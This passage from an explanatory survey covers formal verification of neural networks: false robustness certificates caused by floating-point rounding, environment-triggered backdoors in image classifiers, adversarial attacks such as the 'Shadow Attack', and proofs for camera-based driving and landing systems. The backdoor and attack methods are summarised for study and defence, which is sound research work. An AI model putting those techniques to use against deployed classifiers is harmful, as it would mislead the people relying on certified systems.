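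They ran this search on five implementations of the networks' convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that refuted the certificate. This happened in 32 of the 64 cases using the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, but in only 8 of the 64 using matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor. Changing a library setting could therefore make a network's true certificate false.

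MIPVerify's own rounding may have contributed to some of these failures, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of rounding in the network. It does show that certificates that barely hold are the dangerous ones. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, whose bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness acted as a safety margin. But that margin isn't guaranteed to be large enough, and they also got CROWN to issue false certificates when they could choose the network's weights.

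### A correct proof about a different function

A careful verifier accounts for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds it reports then contain the exact output of the mathematical function, but they may not contain the output of the deployed program. For example, the exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that the result is at least 0.9, but a double-precision program that adds 2⁵³ and 1 first returns 0.

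Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack in 2025. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) explains that their backdoors are triggered by the environment in which the network runs, such as its summation order or number format, and not by anything in the input. One of their MNIST networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in one environment and 0.11 per cent in another, with the same weights. Guessing would score about 10 per cent, so the second environment switched the network to wrong answers rather than merely degrading it. Testing and verifying the network in the first environment would not have revealed this.

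None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested passed every test. However, the network that was hardest for the verifiers never misbehaved in any environment the researchers tried. The verifiers' failure to rule out bad behaviour in that network is so far theoretical, because nobody has seen that behaviour on a real machine.

To fix this, the verifier needs to either model how the deployed program computes or account for every way it might. Better arithmetic inside the verifier would not solve the problem.

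### Networks from honest suppliers

Most of these attacks require someone who wants the verification to fail. That is a realistic worry for a company that buys networks from suppliers it doesn't trust, or for a regulator that certifies them. A team that trains and verifies its own network has less reason to worry about this.

False certificates occur for ordinary networks and unaltered test images. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) trained a small MNIST network in the usual way and moved each image in tiny steps until the network's label for it changed. They then ran a verifier to see whether it would certify the original image up to exactly that distance. It wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or about 16 per cent. This is not the share of certificates that would be false in normal use, because every test used a distance at which a counterexample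 was already known.

The measured distances also contain rounding errors. For simple linear classifiers, the attack succeeded on up to 23 per cent of images when Jin and colleagues measured distance with ordinary arithmetic, but on at most 0.16 per cent when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the distance. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius and the length of the change that broke the guarantee agreed to twelve decimal places.

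Jin and colleagues show that no fixed reduction of the computed radius is safe for every network, because the error depends on the size of the numbers and the number of operations in the calculation. They constructed a linear classifier for which the error reached about 1,000. They recommend calculating the radius with intervals, rounding each one outward, and reporting the lower end of the final interval. In their test on random linear classifiers, this stopped every attack.

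Murray separates rounding in the certifier from rounding in the network. The certificates use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's scores can change. Let the margin m at an image be the winning label's score minus another label's. A change of length ε to the image can reduce the margin by at most Lε, so the image is robust if m > Lε for every other label.

Tobler and colleagues had already built and formally verified a certifier of this type. It calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors, but it assumes that the network makes none either. Murray searched for false certificates on the three networks Tobler's team had used to evaluate it, at perturbation bounds between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none among ordinary images with 8-bit pixel values. The search did find false certificates for radii of roughly two millionths or less, which are far too small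 to matter in practice.

Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger while the exact function hardly changed. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and Tobler and colleagues' certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

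For an honestly trained 32-bit network whose certificates hold by a comfortable margin, rounding probably adds very little to the chance that the theorem fails for the deployed system. An ordinary mistake in converting the network to ONNX may well be a bigger risk, since Cordeiro and colleagues describe that step as largely manual and unverified. But the evidence that rounding errors are small comes from running the network, since the exact-arithmetic certificate would be the same however large they were.

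### Certificates that allow for rounding

To make the certificate cover the network as it runs, Murray subtracts the possible rounding error. The new condition is

m̂ − Lε − E₀ − E > 0,

where m̂ is the margin the computer actually calculates, E₀ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E limits it at every input within distance ε. The exact margin at the original image is at least m̂ − E₀. Moving to another input within ε reduces it by at most Lε, and running the network there can lose at most another E. If what remains is positive, the label cannot change. Before using these limits, the certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can grow too large for the format.

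The error limits hold for any order in which the program adds the products. On the altered networks, Murray's certifier correctly certified nothing at the standard perturbation bounds. On unaltered networks, the stricter check reduces certified accuracy by widely varying amounts. The table gives certified accuracy on four test sets, including HIGGS, a set of simulated particle collisions. In the last column, the certifier also uses measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network, which engineers can make before deployment.

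| Test set | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the perturbation bound, and rounding errors grow with the inputs. A network of the same design lost less than one percentage point on handwritten characters.

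Other tools lose more certified accuracy when they account for rounding. ERAN, an older verifier, has a setting that does this for 32-bit networks. With that setting, its certified accuracy was 90.46 per cent on MNIST but 0.02 per cent on CIFAR-10. With 16-bit numbers, which many accelerators use for speed, Murray's method certifies nothing. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN and most other current verifiers assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Their competition results are therefore proofs about mathematical functions, and anyone who applies them to a running program must also show that they still hold with rounding.

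### Other remedies and their costs

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by using fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of some small step. Sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order, as long as they stay within the range the computer can store. Converting a network to fixed-point, usually to 8-bit integers, can reduce its accuracy. It also produces a new function, so a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the converted one. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying integer networks requires different methods from those mainstream verifiers use.

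Another option is to make execution deterministic by fixing the hardware, the library, the algorithm for each layer and the order of operations. This can rule out faster algorithms, and the theorem may no longer hold after an update to the hardware or software. Determinism is also not enough, because the verifier has to model the arithmetic that the engineers have fixed. For example, a program that always returns 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is deterministic, but a proof that the answer is 1 is false of that program. For verifiers that account for rounding, Jia and Rinard recommend specifying exactly which implementations the results cover.

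Verifying the code itself would be more direct. Software verifiers, which analyse programs in languages such as C, can represent floating-point operations exactly as the computer performs them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a discrepancy this can catch. Mathematically, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at a slightly larger x.

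Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11 per cent of the programs, wrong on 3 per cent, and reached no verdict on the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The verifiers have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark came out, but are still far from handling the networks people deploy.

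Errors inside the verifier have a more practical remedy. A verifier can write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check step by step, so that users have to trust only the checker. The verifier Marabou can produce such proofs, although its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have also written a checker in Imandra, a language in which they can prove the checker correct. This checker calculates exactly but runs more slowly. A checker like this could catch the kind of mistake that MIPVerify made on Zombori and colleagues' networks. It would still accept a correct proof about the exact function of an environment-triggered network, because that proof contains no error.

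Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier, which was possible because Lipschitz certificates need only a small calculation. Using exact fractions made that calculation slow, and the preparation for CIFAR-10 took tens of hours. Murray's version does it in about 20 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding error. Murray proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. It also relies on the computer rounding each operation separately in the standard way, which some specialised hardware does not do. For Lipschitz certificates, users can currently choose between a verified program that certifies an idealised network and an unverified program that certifies the network as it runs.

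## What a perturbation bound means

If the theorem holds for the program that runs, a local robustness certificate guarantees that the network gives the same answer for every input within a distance ε of the original. Whether this is the property people need depends on what a change of size ε looks like and why an input would change by that much.

### From a radius to an image

The smoothing example above gave a certified radius of about 0.64 in straight-line distance, which is typical. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports an average radius of 0.61 with the same amount of noise on photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection.

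A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If every number changes by the same amount a, the straight-line length of the change is a × √150,528, or about 388a. If that length is 0.64, each number changes by 0.00165. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, so this is 0.42 of one level. Nobody could see such a change, and an ordinary image file could not store it.

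The change can also be concentrated in fewer numbers. A change of length 0.64 can alter about 26,600 of them by one full level each, or a single number by 64 per cent of its range, which is 163 levels. But brightening the whole photograph by one level is a change of length 1.52, so the certificate does not cover it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is also hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual measures.

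The other common measure of distance is the largest change to any single number. A bound of 2/255 in this measure lets every number move by up to two levels at once, a total straight-line length of about 3, but it doesn't let any number move by three levels. Readers therefore need to know the distance measure and the scale of the inputs to interpret an ε.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network labels differently. If a network labels a photograph of a stop sign "speed limit" with a certified radius of 0.64, the guarantee is only that changing the photograph by less than 0.64 will not change that incorrect label.

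Cullen and colleagues stress that manipulated inputs can have certificates just as clean ones can, so a certificate doesn't help tell them apart. They also reject the idea that the radius measures how hard an input is to attack. An attacker who computes the radius knows that all smaller changes will fail and can skip them.

They call on certification researchers to fix this by developing a way to distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, setting clear criteria by which practitioners can judge certification methods, and giving more attention to what users expect when told that robustness is "guaranteed".

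Measuring accuracy separately answers part of this objection. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. If a network has a certified accuracy of 66 per cent at some ε, an attacker who may change every image by up to ε cannot push its accuracy below 66 per cent, because no such change can make the network misclassify the images that count towards certified accuracy. The proof assumes that images with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters an image's correct label.

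A system can also compute a certificate for each input as it arrives, and reject the input or call a person when it can't find one. If it finds one and an attacker has changed the original image by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified region, so the network would have given it the same answer. A certified answer can therefore be wrong only if the network is also wrong about the original image. For the CIFAR-10 network described earlier, which labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, that limits certified wrong answers to about 16.5 per cent of images. An attacker can still make many inputs fail the check, which may make the system useless.

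So a single certificate is no evidence that a label is right. Certified accuracy is good evidence of how well a classifier withstands attackers who stay within ε, but Ghiasi and colleagues studied attackers who go beyond it. Their "Shadow Attack" searches for changes that are large by the distance measure but hard to notice, because they are smooth, keep the colour balance and mostly make areas lighter or darker. Against a smoothed classifier, it searches for an altered image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label, since this produces a large certified radius. In one example, the classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, with a large certified radius.

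| Images | Noise σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certificates than the natural images at every noise level. On ImageNet, they were barely larger at the lowest level and not larger at the other two, though the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels. They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval bounds for changes of 8/255. About 33 per cent of the attack images got a certificate for a wrong label, while 28 to 29 per cent of natural images got one for the correct label.

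These certificates are all true, because the attack moved each image further than its certificate covers. But a rule such as "trust any label with a radius above 0.5" would accept many of the attack images.

Sometimes a certificate concerns a different property from the one its users care about. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) attacked a network that classifies recordings of brain activity, and the network's accuracy fell by 25.7 per cent while its certificate still passed. If the certificate had soundly guaranteed that labels would not change under perturbations as large as the attack's, accuracy could not have fallen on the inputs it covered. The certificate must therefore have been unsound or have guaranteed something weaker.

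### Why a larger ε is not always safer

A distant pedestrian in a camera image might take up 40 pixels, or 120 numbers at three per pixel, each differing from the background by 0.2. Erasing the pedestrian changes the image by a distance of 0.2 × √120, or about 2.2. If a network is proven robust within a radius of 2.5 around this image, it must give the same answer with or without the pedestrian, so it is guaranteed to be wrong in one of the two cases.

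When distance means the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. A classifier that is robust at 0.5 around both a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 must give both pictures the label it gives the grey image, so it mislabels at least one of them.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this happens below 0.5 too. They used an MNIST network with a proven accuracy of 87 per cent for changes of up to 0.4. A program altered 100 test digits within that bound, guided by the most similar image of a different digit, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people labelled the results.

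On the 100 automatic alterations, the network gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the people only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade alterations, it agreed with the people 12 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. For 88 per cent of the handmade images, at least 70 per cent of the people chose the same new digit. The proof assumes that the original label stays correct throughout the region, which was false for these images.

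Training for robustness made the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues also tested networks on the automatically altered images that people had labelled differently after the change. An ordinary network agreed with people's new labels on 51 per cent of these images, while five networks built to resist small changes agreed on between 8 and 27 per cent.

Such a network can score well on ordinary tests because MNIST digits are unusually tidy, and a crude feature can predict their labels. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good indicator of whether a digit is an 8. Changes of 0.4 barely affect that count in a high-contrast image, so a network can rely on it and be provably robust, even though the count would be nearly useless for handwriting in general.

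These results contradict the assumption behind Mangal and colleagues' floor, that no change within ε alters what an image shows. Researchers can measure how far apart the images in a dataset are, but they can't check how people would label every image in between. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

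A small ε avoids the worst of this. Changes of up to 2/255 or 8/255, both common bounds for CIFAR-10, rarely alter what a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, yet some researchers have aimed for robustness at 32/255. A larger ε also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as with the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, and in ordinary use the additional mistakes may matter much more than the extra robustness.

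### Attackers who can make large changes

A small ε is a realistic limit on an attacker only if something prevents larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defending networks assumed such a limit. They looked for real systems where it applies, but found no compelling case in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can detect. People who illegally stream a boxing match need only keep it watchable, so they crop the picture or film a television screen. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything.

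The usual example in this literature is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues object that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

An attacker can even succeed without changing anything, by waiting for an ordinary image that the network gets wrong. Defences that reduce ordinary accuracy make this easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested an MNIST defence that nobody had broken within its own bound of 0.3. The defence failed on every image when they altered only the background and left the digit readable. They typically needed six tries to find an error when they drew random lines across an image.

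Researchers have defended the study of small changes in three main ways. The first is that small changes make a clean test case. Testing a classifier on new images normally requires people to label them, but a slightly altered copy keeps the label of its original, so a computer can run the test unaided. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compares the problem to the fruit fly in biology and calls it a toy game that is "not a current, applied security problem". A clean test case is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't support using the resulting certificates in a safety claim. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, report that by 2018 the best solutions to the toy problem did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

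Robustness to small changes may also be a minimum requirement for every system. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a network without it almost certainly isn't robust to realistic attacks, though they concede that having it doesn't imply such robustness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise call it necessary but not sufficient, and add that the problem remains largely unsolved. The argument is convincing for attackers who can edit the input numbers directly, because anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones. It is weaker for attackers who can only paint physical objects, because they can't adjust individual pixels by two levels.

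A perturbation bound matters even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure. A proof would show whether such a failure exists, but only for disturbances within ε.

Mangal and colleagues also defend robustness as a training aim. They cite evidence that networks trained for it tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust, and that more accurate vision networks allow stronger proofs about the whole vehicle. They also cite studies in which such training helped against other kinds of change, contrary to what Gilmer and colleagues found. If ε is used for this reason, it is just a training setting. The case for safety then depends on how the trained network performs, which engineers have to measure whether or not the network has certificates.

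### When the bound matches a physical limit

A perturbation bound is much easier to justify when the inputs are a few measurements and the manufacturer states how far each can be off. Suppose a car measures the distance d to an obstacle in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. A tiny network computes

f(d, v) = ReLU(3v − d) − ReLU(d − 2v),

and the car brakes when f is above 0. The distance sensor is accurate to within 0.5 m and the speed sensor to within 0.2 m/s.

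At readings of 32 m and 15 m/s, the neurons output 13 and 2, so f is 11 and the car brakes. The perturbation bound is the error figure on the sensors' data sheets, which puts the true distance between 31.5 and 32.5 m and the true speed between 14.8 and 15.2 m/s. Over these ranges, the first neuron outputs at least 11.9 and the second at most 2.9, so f is at least 9 and the sensor error does not change the decision.

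This still doesn't show that braking was the right decision. Suppose the car must brake whenever the obstacle is at most two seconds away, which means that the true distance is at most 2v. With the worst sensor errors, the distance reading can then be as much as 0.9 m more than twice the speed reading: 0.5 m from the distance sensor and 2 × 0.2 m from the speed sensor. So the network must brake for every pair of readings with d ≤ 2v + 0.9. For all such readings, 3v − d is at least v − 0.9 and d − 2v is at most 0.9, which gives

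f ≥ v − 1.8.

This proves the requirement for every speed reading above 1.8 m/s, including untested ones. It also reveals a fault at low speed. If the true values are 3.4 m and 1.7 m/s, the obstacle is exactly two seconds away, but the sensors may report 3.9 m and 1.5 m/s. Then f is −0.3 and the car doesn't brake. The engineers could fix this with a separate rule for low speeds.

The proof applies only while the sensor errors stay within the assumed limits. If the errors follow a bell curve and 0.5 m is three standard deviations, about one reading in 370 falls outside the limit, which at ten readings a second is one every 37 seconds on average. A sensor that locks on to the wrong object can be off by tens of metres.

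The two inputs also need separate bounds. If distances up to 200 m and speeds up to 50 m/s are scaled from 0 to 1, the sensor errors become 0.0025 and 0.004. A single ε would have to be 0.004 to cover both, so the network would have to tolerate distance errors of 0.8 m, which never occur. A box with a separate range for each input avoids this.

*Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, by Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), presents a method for finding boxes of this kind that maximises the apothem, the distance from a shape's centre to the middle of a side. Most other methods try to maximise a box's volume. But a box 100 m long and 0.01 m/s wide has the same area as one that measures 1 m by 1 m/s, and only the second is wide enough to contain the sensor errors in the example. The number of verifier calls the new method needs grows only in proportion to the width of the input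 domain. In a preliminary comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the shortest sides of its boxes were at least twice as long as those of boxes from earlier methods.

*Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* also computes an outer box that contains every input with a given label. No certificate for that label can extend beyond this box, so if it is narrower than the sensor error, the engineers need a better sensor or a different network. A companion paper, *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (2026), proves that finding the smallest outer box takes a manageable number of verifier calls, whereas finding the best inner box can be intractable. The first paper's method measures only how much change a network tolerates, so the engineers still have to find out how much change will occur.

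### Inputs that nobody has certified

The braking proof covers every reading in a range, but most published certificates are local, meaning that each covers only inputs close to one test image. A certificate for changes of up to 2/255 covers a new CIFAR-10 photograph only if all 3,072 of its pixel values are within two brightness levels of the test image's, which is true of hardly any new photographs.

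Requiring global robustness, meaning that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, would not solve this problem. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet that requirement. For example, any photograph of a cat can be turned into any photograph of a dog in at most 128 steps that change each pixel value by no more than two levels. If no step may change the label, the cat and the dog must get the same one.

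Researchers therefore use weaker global properties, such as the Lipschitz constant described earlier. Mangal and colleagues favour it because engineers can compute it once, before deployment. The program then needs only a quick comparison to check whether it can certify a new input. It will not certify inputs near the boundary between two labels, so the system needs a safe way to handle them.

When a network has few inputs, engineers can instead divide its whole input range into boxes and verify each one. For the braking network, 25,000 proofs would cover distances up to 200 m and speeds up to 50 m/s, using boxes of 1 m by 0.4 m/s. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, just halving the range of each number would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes.

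Certificates at test points provide a statistical estimate of how often a network will be correct and certifiably robust on new images. Suppose it is both on 6,600 of 10,000 test images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, then implies with 99.9 per cent confidence that it will be both on at least 64.1 per cent of new images. This holds only if the new images come from the same source as the test images, so a different camera or season can invalidate it.

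## Perception: stating what a camera system must see

A driverless car should detect every pedestrian ahead of it, including people who don't resemble anyone in its test photographs. To prove that a network does this, a verifier needs a specification whose input set contains every image with a pedestrian in it, and nobody knows how to write such a specification.

### Why "every image that contains a pedestrian" has no definition

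An image is a list of numbers, so a formal definition of a set of images has to be a condition on those numbers. The braking network described earlier had a condition of this kind, d ≤ 2v + 0.9, but there is no known formula for which brightness values show a person.

The problem appears even in much simpler tasks. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using greyscale images of just 8 by 16 pixels. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and nearly all look like static. Specifying the inputs directly would have required defining which images look like a runway.

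If we could define which images show a pedestrian, we probably wouldn't need the network, as Bollig remarked about pictures of dogs. People can label individual images, but there are too many to label them all. They would also disagree about some, such as a reflection in a shop window or a distant figure four pixels tall. Properties that depend on what an image means usually have no analytical form, which *Science of Safe AI* lists as a general weakness of formal verification.

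Another approach starts from the scene and treats the camera as a function h(s, ξ), where s is the state of the world, such as the position of a pedestrian, and ξ is everything else that affects the picture, such as light and weather. The required set is every image that h produces when s includes a pedestrian. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe cameras this way but point out that h has no closed-form description. Researchers therefore either replace h with something simpler or leave images out of the proof and measure how wrong the perception system tends to be.

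### Certified ranges of brightness, rotation and blur

The simplest replacement for h is a formula that alters one photograph. To model a change in brightness, for example, the specification adds the same number b to every pixel value and lets b range from −0.1 to 0.1. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, b = 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 39, about sixty times the typical smoothing radius of 0.64. But b is the only unknown, so the verifier only has to check images along a line, whereas an ε-ball extends in all 150,528 dimensions.

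Rotation is harder because each pixel of the rotated image blends several pixels of the original, and the blend changes with the angle. The verifier first finds bounds on each pixel that hold for a whole range of angles, then carries these bounds through the network. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) does this for objects within a scene and extends the bounds through the controller and the vehicle's motion. For a patch, such as a sticker on a sign, the specification lets all the pixels in a small block take any value. The verifier must repeat the proof for every position of the block. A 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image has 784 possible positions.

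Each of these proofs shows that the network's answer for one photograph stays the same over the whole range of the formula. The engineer still has to assume that the original answer was right and that real changes follow the formula. Dusk darkens some pixels more than others and lengthens shadows, and drivers switch on their headlights. Moving the camera shifts nearby objects more than distant ones, an effect that rotating a photograph does not reproduce.

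An exact formula, called a homography, describes how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves. Runways are nearly flat, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses this to verify a network that detects whether a runway is in view. The researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels so that verifiers could handle them. They labeled an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels, and as showing none if it covered less than one. They left out images in between, which made the two classes easier to separate but removed the difficult case of a distant runway just coming into view.

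Object detectors, which have to locate things as well as name them, are at a similar stage. The 2025 verification competition included a cut-down version of the YOLOv2 detector, working on images of 52 by 52 pixels. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the property to be verified was that at least one box still identifies the same object, with enough confidence, after any bounded change to the image. This does not rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

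*LipSSD* (2026) describes a more ambitious result by Nirala and Sarkar, who trained and certified a runway detector based on YOLOv2. The detector works on 128-by-128-pixel crops and tolerates small changes to every pixel. A smoothing method can certify both the position and the class of a detected object, but its inventors ran the network 2,000 times for each image. At that rate, a car that processes 20 images a second would need 40,000 runs a second.

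*LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that Kouvaros and colleagues obtained robustness guarantees for a network that finds key points on a runway, from which a landing system can calculate the aircraft's position. It adds that work on vision-based landing usually relies on private data or a single simulator, and rarely describes in detail the conditions the data cover. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that, in practice, assurance of a neural network often consists of testing it on images held back from training.

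### Images from a learned generator

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway images. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They used these images to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that another network can't distinguish from the originals. They then trained a smaller generator, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy the first, because their verifier could not handle the original design.

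The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two variables, z₁ and z₂, that stand for remaining variation, such as which part of a painted dash is in view. The researchers joined the generator to the steering network, so the verifier had to deal with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The smaller generator has 232,000 parameters. The steering network is much smaller. According to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, its layers have eight neurons each, and the original pictures were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels.

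Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed z₁ and z₂. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there. They could not rule out that an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards leaves the runway.

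These results hold for every image the generator can produce, and the engineer has to assume that the camera produces only those images. To check this assumption, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The closest images mostly looked right, but exact matches are unlikely. The generator has only four inputs, so its images lie on a surface of at most four dimensions in the 128-dimensional space of images, and a little sensor noise will almost always push a real image off that surface. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers hardly any real images. Verifying a small ε-ball around every generated image would cover more of them, but Katz and colleagues left this for later work.

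They also adjusted the specification after seeing their first results. The generator drew strange artefacts when z₁ or z₂ was near either end of its range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was probably sensible, and it hardly changed how well the generator matched the training images. But it is still a case of revising a specification to suit the program, which De Millo and colleagues warned about.

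Pixel distance is not a very good test of a generator. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, suggest comparing how the vehicle's state estimator or controller responds to real and generated images. They also argue that a generator can easily learn blur or a change in contrast but not lens flare, because flare appears suddenly at certain angles and a neural network's output varies continuously with its input. For such effects, they propose a separate classifier that predicts which parts of the image will be affected.

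Generators can also produce altered versions of a given photograph. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained one generator for each kind of change, including fog and blur. They then verified small classifiers against every version of an image that the generator could produce within a limit δ. The table shows how many of 100 correctly labelled images they certified.

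| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |

These numbers are hard to relate to conditions on a road. The limit δ is not a visibility in metres, and the generator scales it differently for each image, so δ = 0.2 can mean more fog in one image than in another. Despite the paper's title, a computer program also generated the fog in the training images, so the certificates cover a network's approximation of simulated fog.

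The method is still useful for finding faults. When verification fails, it may produce an image that people can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator caused the failure. Training on the expected change raised the certified share for slanted digits at δ = 0.1 from 62.4 to 86.6 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 97.9 to 97.2 per cent.

Akinwande and colleagues obtained the strongest recent result of this type in September 2026. They verified an emergency braking system that estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel images and sends a braking command 20 times a second. They considered starting distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, and divided this range of conditions into 10,000 cells.

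| Source of images | Verified by | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New generator, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The perception network is not responsible for most of the unsafe cells. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.9 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. From just under a third of the starting states, no controller could avoid the obstacle.

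The new generator's extra inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting, so engineers can tell which conditions a proof covers. They can't do this with a GAN, because nobody knows what an input value such as z₁ = 0.8 corresponds to. The new generator also matched unseen frames better than the earlier colour GAN, with 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million. But all the frames came from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

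The colour result also required a different perception network from the one in the original benchmark. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average. They verified only 10 cells with the original attention-based network, whose average error was 0.17 metres. Engineers who want a proof may have to choose the less accurate network.

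### Perception contracts

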